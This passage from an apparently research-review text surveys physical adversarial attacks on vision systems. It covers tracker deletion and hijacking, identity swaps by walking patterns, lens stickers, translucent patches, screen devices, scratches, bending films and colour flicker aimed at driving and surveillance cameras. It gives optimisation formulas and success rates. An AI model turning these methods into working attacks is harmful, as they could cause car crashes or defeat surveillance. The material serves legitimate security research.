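5. A detected box without a match becomes a new track only after it has appeared in several frames in a row. A track without a match continues on predictions alone, and the tracker deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses.

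The number of missed detections before a tracker deletes a track varies widely. In the main setting of *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), taken from earlier research, the tracker creates a track after 6 detections in a row and deletes it after 60 misses, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives much lower thresholds for two open-source driving systems, 6 misses for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker of a car approaching a stopped vehicle loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash.

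Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss an object in 85 percent of frames, about the rate the stop-sign posters reached indoors. If the misses are independent, the chance of n in a row is 0.85ⁿ.

| Frames missed | 6 misses in a row | 30 in a row | 60 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 38% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 95% | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 94% | 74% | 55% |

An attack that succeeds on most individual frames can therefore have almost no effect on a tracker with a long memory. The table gives the chance for one particular run of frames, but the chance is higher over a longer video because it contains more runs. In ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, an attack with an 85 percent miss rate has about a 28 percent chance of causing 30 consecutive misses at least once.

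### Why real misses come in runs

Two real frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show an object at nearly the same distance and angle and in nearly the same light, so a detector that misses it in one will probably miss it in the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call the assumption that frames are independent unrealistic for complex detectors that run many times a second. The table therefore understates the risk that a tracker will delete the object. An 85 percent miss rate could consist of 85 missed frames followed by 15 detections, and a tracker with a 30-miss threshold would then certainly delete it.

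The same assumption can make a tracker drop objects too early. Motro and Ghosh describe a car that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps. The tracker initially puts the probability that the car exists at 99.9 percent and assumes a 5 percent chance of each miss. If it treats the misses as independent, the probability falls to 11 percent. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5 percent, and the tracker is more likely to keep the track.

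Consecutive misses help the attacker only if they come at the right time. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with patterns from three published attacks and filmed them from a road, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often each of four detectors missed the signs at each distance. They then had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles an hour (40 to 56 km/h) and removed detections at the measured miss rates. None of the attacks made the car run the sign, although the most effective one had an average miss rate of 71 percent.

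That average is a poor measure of the attack because it includes distances beyond 20 metres, where the detector, YOLOv2, also missed every unaltered sign. A plain stop sign would have a miss rate of 66 percent by the same measure. Closer to the sign, where the car still had time to brake, the detectors found the altered signs often enough to maintain the track.

Wang and colleagues then optimised patterns for distances between the farthest point at which the detector finds an unaltered sign and the last point at which the car can still stop. They also changed the optimiser to sample sign sizes in proportion to how many frames a car moving at constant speed would record of each. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so the car records far more frames of small signs than of large ones, and the number of frames at width s is proportional to 1/s².

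With the new patterns, the car ran the sign about 70 percent of the time on average, up from zero. At 35 miles an hour, with YOLOv5 as the detector, the patterns succeeded in 98 percent of runs across deletion thresholds of 5, 6 and 40 misses. Raising the threshold gave little protection because the detector missed the sign almost continuously between 20 and 35 metres. The simulation removed detections independently within each stretch of about five metres, so it reproduced the clustering of misses by distance but not shorter streaks of misses.

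### Posters that draw a tracker away

Some trackers follow only one chosen target, for example so that a drone can film a person. GOTURN, a neural network of this kind, takes two crops of the same region, one from the previous frame and one from the current frame, and outputs the target's new box. The region surrounds the target's last box and is twice its width and height. An error can become permanent because if the box slips off the target, the region GOTURN searches next moves with it.

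In 2019, Wiyatno and Xu, in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, designed posters that make the GOTURN tracker lose the person it is following. They had full access to GOTURN's weights and optimised the posters over random simulated scenes, much as other researchers had done for printed patches. The posters worked best when optimised to shrink the tracker's box. Posters that made the box grow disturbed the tracking, but they also enlarged the search region, so the person usually remained inside it and the tracker recovered.

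The strongest posters contained dark striped patches, and GOTURN's bounding box moved to these as the person walked past. The box could return to the person if they completely covered the patch, but it moved back to the patch as soon as they walked on.

Wiyatno and Xu showed the posters on a 50-inch television and filmed people with a drone. The tracker's box locked strongly onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs with a stationary drone, but in only 6 of 18 when the drone was following the person. A moving drone often flew past the poster and brought the person back into the search region, and motion blur probably also weakened the pattern. The researchers calibrated the colours to the light in the room, which favoured the attack. However, the poster does work on a live feed, as a printed patch does.

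### Hijacking a track

A multi-object tracker detects objects again in every frame, so one wrong box does not move its whole search. Jia and colleagues exploited the tracker's correction step. Their patch makes the detector drop an object's real box and output a false one slightly to the side, close enough to match the existing track.

Suppose a parked car's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. A false box of the same size, shifted 50 pixels towards the road, has an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. The Kalman filter then estimates that the car is moving and predicts a position farther into the road with each frame. When the attack stops, the detector finds the real car again, but if the predicted box is more than about 54 pixels away, the tracker doesn't match it to the car.

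The false track continues until it reaches the deletion threshold, and the real car has no track until it reaches the creation threshold. With the settings used by Jia and colleagues, the false track lasts two seconds and the real car is untracked for a fifth of a second. They describe moving a parked car's track into the lane to cause an emergency stop, and moving the track of the car ahead out of the lane to cause a collision. A single hijack with these settings seems more likely to cause the emergency stop, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers less than three metres in a fifth of a second.

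They tested the attack on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones, with YOLOv3 as the detector. The attack needed to fool two to three frames on average. Fooling three frames succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, while fooling one succeeded 30 or 50 percent of the time, depending on how much weight the filter put on new detections. An attack that only erased the real box succeeded in at most about 25 percent of cases before it reached the deletion threshold.

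These rates apply only once the patch has fooled the detector, which is the harder part. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original method was only about a quarter as successful as its own, which averaged 98.1 percent. The two papers need not contradict each other, because the lower figure probably includes patches that never produced the false box. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the original objective, which adds together the goals of creating a false box and placing it correctly. The gradients for these goals can conflict. ControlLoc first optimises the patch until the real box disappears and the false one appears, then adjusts the false box's position.

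ControlLoc requires full access to the detector but not to the tracker, because trackers tend to use similar matching thresholds. Across four detectors and four trackers, it needed an average of 2.8 frames. Its physical evidence is also stronger than that of Jia and colleagues, who computed patches for individual frames of finished recordings. Ma and colleagues put a patch on the back of a real car and succeeded in 77.5 percent of tests. In a simulator running Baidu Apollo, the attack caused the intended collision or emergency stop in an average of 81.3 percent of runs.

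### Swapping identities by movement alone

Surveillance operators may care more about who each person is than about a gap in detection. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that hiding someone in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers their identity later. Printed patterns can also target the identity a system assigns to a person. *PapMOT* (2025) presents a printable patch for people and tests it digitally and physically against two multi-object trackers.

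*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who walks so that the tracker assigns the attacker's identity to a bystander, without using any pattern. A guard following suspect 0 on the screen would then be following the wrong person.

The attack works because the Hungarian algorithm minimises the total mismatch over all pairs. For example, two people have boxes 40 pixels wide. The attacker has hurried up behind the bystander, so the tracker predicts the attacker at pixel 106 and the bystander at 100. But the attacker brakes and is at 96, while the bystander is at 104. If mismatch is 1 minus the IoU, keeping the identities gives a mismatch of 0.40 for the attacker and 0.18 for the bystander, a total of 0.58. Exchanging them gives a total of only 0.28, so the tracker exchanges them, and the filter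 then updates the attacker's old track with the bystander's movements.

A robot or an automated vehicle could calculate its best next step in every frame if it knew the camera's position and settings. Wang and colleagues propose two simpler manoeuvres for people. An attacker behind the target catches up quickly and stops. An attacker in front walks towards the target, turns as the target passes and accelerates in the same direction.

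In simulation, the calculated paths always succeeded against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the attacker knew. The same paths caused identity swaps in 45 to 93 percent of runs on five other trackers, compared with 0 to 16 percent when people crossed paths without an attack. The simulation favored the attacker, because both people looked identical and the tracker received exact bounding boxes even when one person blocked the other from view.

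Members of the research team then tried the simple manoeuvres outdoors, filmed from a rooftop and from the front of a car. Success rates ranged from 0 to 45 percent, depending on the tracker, the camera position and the clothing. One tracker confused similarly dressed people in 45 percent of attacks seen from the rooftop, compared with 14 percent of ordinary crossings. StrongSORT, which compares appearance and adapts its filter to the quality of the detections, resisted every attack in five of six test settings. Different clothing usually reduced the success rate against other trackers that compare appearance. The attack can therefore work on a live camera, but it is unreliable when a person has to judge the timing by eye.

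### False objects and tracking scores

Hijacking and identity swaps affect one or two objects. An attacker who can alter the digital frames may instead disrupt the tracking of a whole scene, and researchers measure that damage with scores for the entire video. HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, is the geometric mean of two scores, one for how accurately the system detects objects and one for how consistently it keeps their identities. An older score, multiple object tracking accuracy or MOTA, subtracts errors from a perfect score:

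MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) / real objects

The counts cover all frames. MOTA can become negative because nothing limits the number of false boxes, so errors can outnumber real objects. With 100 real objects, 20 misses and 180 false boxes, MOTA is 1 − 200/100, or −100 percent.

*Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) paired the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT) on drives in the CARLA driving simulator. The perturbation shrank every candidate box and raised its confidence, so the detector output many small false objects. It changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

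Updating the perturbation for every frame lowered HOTA from 53–56 percent to 15–17 percent for the trackers using YOLOv3. MOTA fell as low as −772.6 percent, which means almost nine errors for every real object. YOLOv4 produced fewer false boxes, and the trackers using it kept a HOTA of 25–27 percent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise a tracker. This seems to contradict the title of the paper by Jia and colleagues because the two papers describe different tasks. To erase an object, the attacker must make the detector miss it throughout the deletion period, whereas a false object only needs to appear long enough to pass the creation threshold, which is 3 to 6 frames in the driving settings above.

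The attack also didn't need the whole video in advance. It made one small update per frame and carried the perturbation forward, so false boxes were rare at first and then accumulated. In principle, it could run on a live feed if the attacker knew the detector's weights, controlled the digital frames and could compute a gradient before the next frame arrived.

Wu and colleagues also tried a single universal perturbation, trained in advance on one of the seven simulated maps, but it generally did less damage. Most of its false boxes were labeled as birds by YOLOv3 and as chairs by YOLOv4. A driving system that tracks mainly vehicles would often filter these out, so scores that include them are a limited measure of safety.

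### Trackers that carry memory between frames

Some newer trackers use a neural network instead of a separate Kalman filter and matching algorithm. The network stores each object's appearance and movement in a list of numbers, called a track query, and passes it from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presents FADE, a pair of attacks on this memory.

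Query flooding exploits the fixed limit on the number of tracks the network can hold. The perturbation creates confident false tracks that resemble known objects and fill the available places. Memory corruption instead makes a real object's current query as different as possible from its previous one and pushes its values towards zero, so the tracker cannot connect the object with its earlier track.

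The researchers compared FADE with Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes, on five trackers and footage of dense crowds. Both attacks used full access to the models and the same limit of 8 out of 255 on pixel changes. The table gives HOTA in percent.

| Tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 42.1 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
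| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

Memory corruption had by far its largest advantage on MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory. On MOTR, MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, query flooding did about as much damage as the older attack. The flooding score for Samba is doubtful because the detection and association scores from the same test imply a HOTA of no more than 29.

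An error in this kind of memory can persist after the picture returns to normal. In one example, Bouzidi and colleagues altered only frame 10, and MeMOTR dropped every track in frame 11. It didn't start tracking people again until frame 25, although the frames in between were clean. But computing the perturbation took about three seconds per frame on a graphics processor, which is far too slow for a live feed.

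Bouzidi and colleagues simulated two physical attacks in software. Other researchers had already used sound to shake a camera's stabiliser, which blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference to put coloured stripes across it. The team kept both simulated effects within the ranges reported for real cameras and optimised them against the trackers. On the crowd footage, simulated blur reduced MOTR's HOTA from 55.1 to 36.2 percent and MOTRv2's from 59.6 to 54.4 percent. The team did not test either attack on a real camera, where an attacker would have to produce the optimised blur or stripes at exactly the right moment.

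## A fixed pattern on the lens

A pattern on the lens affects every object in view, so someone who wants a camera to misread stop signs needs access only to the camera, but has little control over detail. Juncheng Li and colleagues describe their camera stickers as the first attack of this kind on a real camera, and nearly all of their method deals with that loss of detail.

### Why a dot on the lens becomes a blur

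A camera focused on a distant scene collects light from each point in it across the whole opening of the lens and focuses that light to one point on the sensor. A small opaque dot in front of the lens blocks only part of the light, so the camera still records what is behind the dot, slightly dimmed and tinted. The dot is far too close to be in focus, so its image spreads into a large spot on the sensor, called the circle of confusion (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*).

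In a simple lens model, a dot of width s at distance D in front of the lens makes a blur about (A + s) · f/D wide on the sensor, where A is the width of the opening and f is the focal length. If the dot is smaller than the opening, it blocks a share (s/A)² of the light at the centre of the blur. With an opening of 2 mm, a focal length of 4 mm and a sticker 10 mm away, a dot 1 mm wide makes a blur of 1.2 mm, almost a third of the width of a 4 mm sensor, and blocks 25 percent of the light at its centre. A dot half as wide makes a blur of 1 mm and blocks only 6 percent.

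Li and colleagues saw the same effect with real dots. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot made the blur more transparent but no smaller.

Fine patterns disappear for the same reason. In the example, two tiny dots 0.1 mm apart on the sticker produce blurs that are each 0.8 mm wide, with centres only 0.04 mm apart on the sensor, so they merge. A sticker can therefore add only a few soft blobs to the image, without the pixel-by-pixel control of a universal perturbation added in software.

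### The blending formula

Li and colleagues describe each blob as a mixture of the original picture and the colour of the dot. For the pixel in row i and column j:

new value = (1 − α) · x + α · γ

α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

d = [(i − i₀)² + (j − j₀)²] / r²

Here x is the pixel's original value and γ is the dot's colour as the camera records it. The opacity α is the share of the dot's colour in the mixture. It reaches its maximum, α_max, a number between 0 and 1, at the blob's centre, (i₀, j₀). The radius r, in pixels, sets the blob's size, and the exponent β sets how sharp its edge is. With β = 1 the opacity falls off in a smooth bell shape, while a very large β gives a disc with a hard edge.

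Suppose a pixel has the value 200, the dot's colour is 50, the peak opacity is 0.3 and β is 1. At the centre, d is 0 and the new value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. One radius away, d is 1, the opacity has dropped to 0.3/e, or about 0.11, and the new value is about 183. Two radii away, the new value is 199, a change nobody would notice.

The change depends on both the dot and the scene. A pixel already at 50 stays at 50, so the same sticker has a strong effect on a bright sky and almost none on a dark road. If there are several dots, the program applies the formula once for each, using each result as the input to the next. A second identical dot in the same place would lower the 155 to about 124.

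### From printed dots to an attack

The formula allows many blobs that no sticker could produce. When Li and colleagues let an optimiser choose all the parameters freely, it found a digital pattern that made a classifier label 83 percent of street-sign pictures as projectors, but the blobs were too opaque to escape notice and their colours too bright to print. The researchers therefore measured what real dots look like first, and then searched only among those.

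For the measurements, they printed dots on transparent sheets with an office laser printer. They fixed the camera in place and photographed the same scene with and without a dot in front of the lens. A program then adjusted the parameters until the formula, applied to the clean photograph, reproduced the photograph with the dot as closely as possible. It measured closeness by structural similarity, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. The program needed a good first guess of the dot's position, because it gets no useful gradient when the simulated dot does not overlap the real one.

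Li and colleagues used fifty dots to derive one shared radius, peak opacity and exponent. They used fifty printed colours to derive a conversion for each colour channel, which multiplies the printed value by one constant and adds another to give the recorded value. They then kept ten colours, chosen by how often a single randomly placed dot of each colour made a classifier fail. Only the positions of the dots and the choice among these ten colours remained open.

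The search went as follows:

1. The attacker collects about 1,000 pictures of one kind of object, such as keyboards, and chooses a wrong label, such as "computer mouse".
2. For the first dot, a program tries every position on a grid of 45 by 45 points in each of the ten colours, 20,250 combinations in all. It keeps the combination that does most to push the classifier away from the right label and towards the chosen one, added up over all the pictures.
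3. It does the same for each of the other dots while holding the rest fixed, and repeats the whole round until the result stops improving.
4. It fine-tunes the positions by gradient. The colours stay as they are, since the attacker can't move gradually from one of ten fixed colours to another.

The exhaustive second step is slow but necessary. Starting from random positions, the gradient usually leads to a poor solution.

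### What the sticker achieved

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a classifier that sorts still images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They ran it on each frame of their videos separately.

The abstract's figure of 49.6 percent comes from a digital test in which a program blended ten simulated dots into ImageNet test pictures of keyboards. It is the share of those pictures that the classifier labelled as a mouse. The rate was 27.9 percent with one dot and 38.2 percent with seven, so it was still rising at ten. The researchers limited the real stickers to six dots to keep them inconspicuous. In a digital test with six dots, ResNet-50 labelled 36 percent of the keyboards as a mouse and 48 percent correctly, down from 85 percent correct on the clean pictures. Across 50 random pairs of an object and a chosen wrong label, six dots produced that label in 31 percent of pictures on average.

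The physical test consisted of five 1,000-frame videos of an object, filmed through printed six-dot stickers from changing angles and distances.

| Object | Frames with the right label | Frames with the attacker's label | Frames with another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 271 | 548 (mouse) | 181 |
| Keyboard | 320 | 522 (space bar) | 158 |
| Street sign | 194 | 605 (guitar pick) | 201 |
| Street sign | 222 | 525 (envelope) | 253 |
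| Coffee mug | 330 | 427 (candle) | 243 |
| All five | 1,337 (26.7%) | 2,627 (52.5%) | 1,036 (20.7%) |

The attacker's label was the most common in every video, so a vote over the frames would have produced that wrong label. This answers one of the early objections to physical attacks, at least for single-object classifiers.

The physical stickers did better than the same number of dots in the digital tests, which is unusual. One likely reason is that each video shows a single object, while the ImageNet pictures show hundreds of different keyboards and signs. Frames of one object resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry much less information than 1,000 separate pictures.

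Li and colleagues report no video of the same objects without the sticker. They tested clean pictures only from ImageNet, where ResNet-50 got 36 percent of street signs wrong. An unknown share of the errors on video would therefore have occurred without the sticker. The missing comparison matters less for the attacker's labels, because the classifier labeled no clean keyboard "mouse" and no clean street sign "guitar pick". It matters more for "space bar", because a space bar is part of a keyboard and a close-up could get that label without any attack.

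### Hiding stop signs from a detector

A detector is harder to fool through the lens than a classifier, because it examines thousands of candidate boxes in every frame and the blobs may not lie over the object at all. In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, set out to hide every stop sign from the detector YOLOv5 while leaving cars, people and other objects visible. They used eight soft-edged ovals with a peak opacity of 0.4, whose position, size, slant and colour an optimiser could change. It minimised a weighted sum of four terms:

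L = 0.74 · C + 0.15 · B + 0.10 · U + 0.01 · N

C is the detector's confidence in the stop sign, and B measures how well the detector's box fits the sign's true position. U is the average change in confidence for all other classes, so it penalises patterns that disrupt their detection. N is the non-printability score also used for printed patches.

C multiplies the score for containing any object by the score for being a stop sign. Thys and colleagues had hidden people most effectively by lowering the first score alone, but Zolfi and colleagues got adequate results only with the product. This is probably because they wanted to hide stop signs but not cars, and a pattern that lowers the general object score across the whole frame would hide both.

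In digital tests, average precision fell from 95.2 to 52.7 percent for stop signs and from 100 to 82.7 percent for the other classes. The other classes started at 100 percent because YOLOv5 itself had supplied their labels. Stronger patterns hid more signs but also reduced detection of the other classes more. With fifteen ovals, average precision was 47.9 percent for stop signs and 72.5 percent for the other classes, compared with 91.2 and 95.4 percent with three ovals.

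The pattern also transferred well to Faster R-CNN, a detector the optimiser had never used. That detector's score for stop signs fell from 94.3 to 54.5 percent, while its score for other classes fell by only eight points. Shirt patterns had transferred much less well between similar detectors. Large blobs may transfer better because they do not depend on fine detail that each model processes differently, though Zolfi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

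For the physical test, they printed the pattern on a transparent sheet of about 15 by 8 millimetres, put it on a webcam and filmed a computer screen showing driving videos. They counted the objects that YOLOv5 found without a patch but missed with one.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
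| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The most informative comparison is with the random ovals, which hid about half as many stop signs as the optimised ones, so a good part of the effect comes from having any blobs on the lens. Optimisation barely changed how many other objects were hidden, which is good evidence that the pattern selectively hides stop signs. The random ovals' effect also casts some doubt on the earlier sticker results, because Li and colleagues did not film through randomly placed dots.

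A screen is flat, evenly lit and always at the same distance from the webcam, so the test avoided most of the conditions that weaken physical attacks outdoors. In most scenes YOLOv5 eventually found the stop sign, but so late that a car would have little time to react. For a moving car, this delay may matter more than the average of 42 percent.

### Colour films on a Tesla

Zolfi and colleagues also put plain films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a red film, the car's driver-assistance system did not detect a stop sign. With a cyan film, it displayed a red traffic light as green. Cyan film absorbs red light and lets green and blue through, so it removes the colour that identifies a red traffic light.

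The researchers did not use an optimiser to design these films and needed no knowledge of Tesla's model. They presented the two cases as a proof of concept and did not report the number of trials. In the webcam test, films of the same colours also made YOLOv5 miss more than 80 percent of all other objects, which the researchers compare to covering the lens completely. A system that monitors its own camera is much more likely to detect such a film than a few faint ovals.

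### A display that changes its pattern

A single sticker has to work for every sign that comes into the camera's view. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents EvilEye, which replaces the sticker with a device slightly larger than a smartwatch that sits in front of the camera. The device contains a small screen and a beam splitter, a piece of half-reflecting glass that lets the camera capture the road and the screen's pattern at once. A second camera, or a GPS receiver with a map of traffic signs, detects which sign is coming. The device then shows a pattern prepared for that type of sign and can switch it off afterwards.

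EvilEye works on a live feed because the optimiser computes each pattern in advance, from 1,000 pictures of that type of sign.

The screen's colours and the camera's blur distort the pattern in ways that are hard to describe with a formula, so Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. They showed 10,000 random dot patterns on the screen, photographed each one and subtracted a photograph taken with the screen off. From these pairs, the network learned how any dot pattern would look to the camera. The attack then used a search much like the one for stickers, first over a grid and then by gradient, but with 100 dots and with the network predicting how each pattern would look to the camera.

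The tests used model signs three centimetres wide at distances of up to 47 centimetres, which corresponds to a real sign at 12 metres. Indoors, the patterns caused a traffic-sign classifier to make errors in 100 percent of frames at up to 600 lux and in 88.7 percent at 3,000 lux, which the researchers compare to noon on an overcast day. Outdoors, the two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, missed nearly every sign at up to 600 lux but found more in brighter light.

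Daylight weakens the attack because the screen can only add light, and a given amount changes a bright scene less than a dark one. To make EvilEye work in direct sun, Han and colleagues put a dark filter in front of it that removed about 90 percent of the light from the scene but none from the screen. With the filter, they report success above 80 percent at 60,000 lux. They also fixed the camera's exposure and white balance. A camera that adjusts both might partly undo the effect or strengthen it.

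Han and colleagues sampled 1,000 routes, each with about 100 signs, from a map of real traffic signs. Switching between patterns, with a separate one for each type of sign, had a clearly higher success rate than using one pattern for all. In weak light, patterns made on one of the two detectors also worked on the other, but patterns made on a detector almost never fooled the classifier. The neural network also limits the attack because it models one particular screen and camera. An attacker would have to repeat the measurements for a different camera, and perhaps after a software update.

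### Scratches that act only in bright light

The scratches studied by He and colleagues need no electronics to switch their effect on and off. A scratch on the lens or its cover has little effect in ordinary light, but it scatters the beam of a headlight, or a bright reflection from a car's body, into a long streak across the picture. The researchers used these streaks to attack models that estimate distance from a single camera. The attack uses two straight scratches, each described by an angle and an offset, so the attacker chooses only four numbers. An optimiser selected them without gradients, by simulating scratches and checking the distance that a surrogate model estimated for the target car.

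On night-time driving footage, optimised scratches reduced one model's estimate of the distance to the target car by 32 percent and increased another's by 36 percent. Random scratches shifted the same two models' estimates by 3 and 6 percent. The optimised scratches kept between 24 and 92 percent of their effect on scenes and vehicles that the optimiser had not used, depending on the model and the direction of the error.

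The physical test has the most careful controls of any lens attack described here. He and colleagues stacked two cameras with identical covers, engraved scratches on one cover and filmed a car driving towards both. The difference between the two cameras' distance estimates shows the effect of the scratches, but not the error relative to the true distance. This difference was largest when the car was about 20 metres away, where the scratched camera's estimate was about 26 metres in the strongest case. When the researchers switched off the car's lights at night, the difference shrank to between 0.1 and 1.6 percent on average. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates differed by up to 5.7 percent at night, so small differences in the night recordings are weak evidence that the scratches had an effect.

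The problem also affected a commercial stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. When He and colleagues scratched one side of the camera, it reported a surface about two metres ahead, although the nearest real surface was 21 metres away.

### A strip found without access to the model

The sticker, the ovals and EvilEye all rely on the target model's gradients. *Adversarial Camera Patch*, a 2024 conference paper by Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues, uses only the labels and confidence scores that a detector returns. The pattern is a single translucent strip across the lens, described by its position, colour, width and opacity. With so few parameters, an attacker can search for an effective strip by trial and error.

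The attack uses particle swarm optimisation to choose the strip's settings. A program starts with a group of random strips and measures how confident the detector remains with each one. It then changes each strip's settings, partly in the direction they last moved, partly towards the best settings that strip has had so far, and partly towards the best any strip in the group has had. The search ends as soon as the detector misses or mislabels the sign.

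In digital tests on Chinese traffic signs with YOLOv5, a strip covering a tenth of the picture's width at 0.3 opacity succeeded on 93.8 percent of pictures, after an average of 82 queries. The faintest strip of that width, at 0.1 opacity, succeeded on 40.1 percent after 343 queries. Tiliwalidi and colleagues compare the first result with the camera sticker's 49.6 percent, but the tasks differ. Their search could choose a different strip for each picture, while a single sticker had to work on all the pictures and produce a chosen label.

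The physical tests used a phone camera and less than seven dollars' worth of materials. Indoors, the strip fooled the detector in 78.2 percent of frames showing two identical signs and in 96.3 percent of frames showing two different ones. Outdoors, with real signs 4 to 12 metres away, the paper reports a success rate of 83.3 percent in its text but 88.3 percent in a comparison table. The average over its 27 combinations of distance and angle is 83.7 percent, which supports the lower figure.

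The search probably contributed less than these rates suggest. Changing the strip's colour made little difference. With a strip covering 90 percent of the picture at high opacity, the search needed 1.2 queries on average, so almost any first guess worked. Tiliwalidi and colleagues did not test a randomly placed strip, but the random ovals on the webcam suggest that one would have caused some of the errors too.

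### A film that turns the view

An attacker can also shift the camera's view without changing its colours. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, lists *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, by Marco Calipari and co-authors at the Technical University of Munich, as the best-paper award winner. The researchers covered cameras and lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. The picture stays sharp enough for a detector to recognise cars and people with nearly its usual confidence, but everything appears in the wrong direction.

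At 20 metres, a shift of 20 degrees moves an object about seven metres sideways, or roughly two traffic lanes. The team tested shifts of this size in simulation, in the laboratory and on an automated research vehicle. They found serious errors in camera-based lane detection and in lidar-based estimates of the vehicle's own movement, which could steer a car into the opposite lane. The film isn't an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because no optimiser chose it to exploit a weakness of a particular model. Any software that relies on the camera's original alignment would calculate the wrong positions, so the attacker needs no surrogate model and does not depend on transfer.

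### Access and visible traces

A pattern on a lens affects only one camera, but it does so wherever that camera goes, whereas a pattern on a stop sign can affect every car that passes. The lens is therefore the better choice for an attacker targeting a particular car or building. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that the attacker might reach the camera through its supply chain, and He and colleagues suggest that it could happen during parking, servicing or inspection. Han and colleagues consider surveillance and authentication cameras easier targets because they are often within reach.

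Someone who can touch a lens could also cover it with tape, but Han and colleagues point out that automated vehicles often detect an obstructed camera and switch off functions such as automated steering, so a subtle pattern is useful only if the system otherwise keeps working normally. The translucent ovals partly meet this condition. YOLOv5 still found 78 percent of the other objects, but missing the rest could attract attention.

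The pattern also stays on the camera as evidence. Li and colleagues expected people to mistake their blurs for dust but did not test this with observers, and a person who wiped the lens might remove the sticker without recognising it. He and colleagues argue that an inspector who finds a printed sheet on a lens will know somebody put it there, while a scratch looks like ordinary wear. A sticker's blobs also stay at the same pixels while the scene moves behind them, so detection software could look for them. A scratch is harder to detect this way because its streak moves with the light that causes it.

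## Flickering light and the timing of the sensor

An attacker who uses light leaves nothing on the lens or the object and can switch the attack off. A lamp gives less control over the picture than a printed pattern does, because it lights a whole room or sign at once, so the attacker works mainly with timing. Slow changes in the light make one frame brighter or redder than the next, while changes too fast for people to notice can put stripes into a single frame.

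### One colour offset per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, attacked action recognisers by adding the same colour to every pixel of a frame and changing that colour from frame to frame. For frame t of a clip:

altered frame = xₜ + δₜ

Here xₜ is the original frame and δₜ is three numbers, the offsets for red, green and blue. Each frame gets only a uniform tint, so the adversarial pattern is in the order of the tints. The main target, the model I3D, takes clips of 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker can choose 270 numbers for each clip, compared with about 13.5 million in an attack that changes every pixel separately.

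An optimiser looks for the sequence that minimises:

L(δ) + λ · [β₁ · D₁(δ) + β₂ · D₂(δ)]

L measures how far the model still is from giving a wrong answer, averaged over the training videos. It falls to zero once a wrong label leads the right one by a set margin, and from then on the optimiser only reduces the flicker. The weights λ, β₁ and β₂ control how much the two penalties matter:

D₁ = (1/3T) · Σ δₜ²

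D₂ = (1/3T) · Σ [(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²]

T is the number of frames, and the sums run over all frames and the three colours. D₁ keeps the offsets small. The first part of D₂ penalises differences between neighbouring frames, and the second penalises sudden changes of direction. Offsets that rise steadily through 0, 2, 4 and 6 add nothing to the second part during the rise, but a single jump from 0 to 6 and back adds 216 before the division by 3T.

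There is a tradeoff between the penalties on size and roughness. On a difficult clip of a juggler, penalising only size gave offsets that averaged 3.0 percent of the brightness range and changed by 4.8 percent from one frame to the next. Penalising only roughness gave offsets of 7.5 percent that changed by 2.2 percent. Pony and colleagues judged the smoother flicker less noticeable, although it was more than twice as strong.

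### Starting at any frame

An attacker on a live feed cannot know where clips begin, so Pony and colleagues shifted the sequence by a random number of frames in every round of the optimisation and moved the frames pushed off the end back to the start. The resulting sequence can loop continuously. The random shifts in time serve the same purpose as the random views used when optimising a printed pattern.

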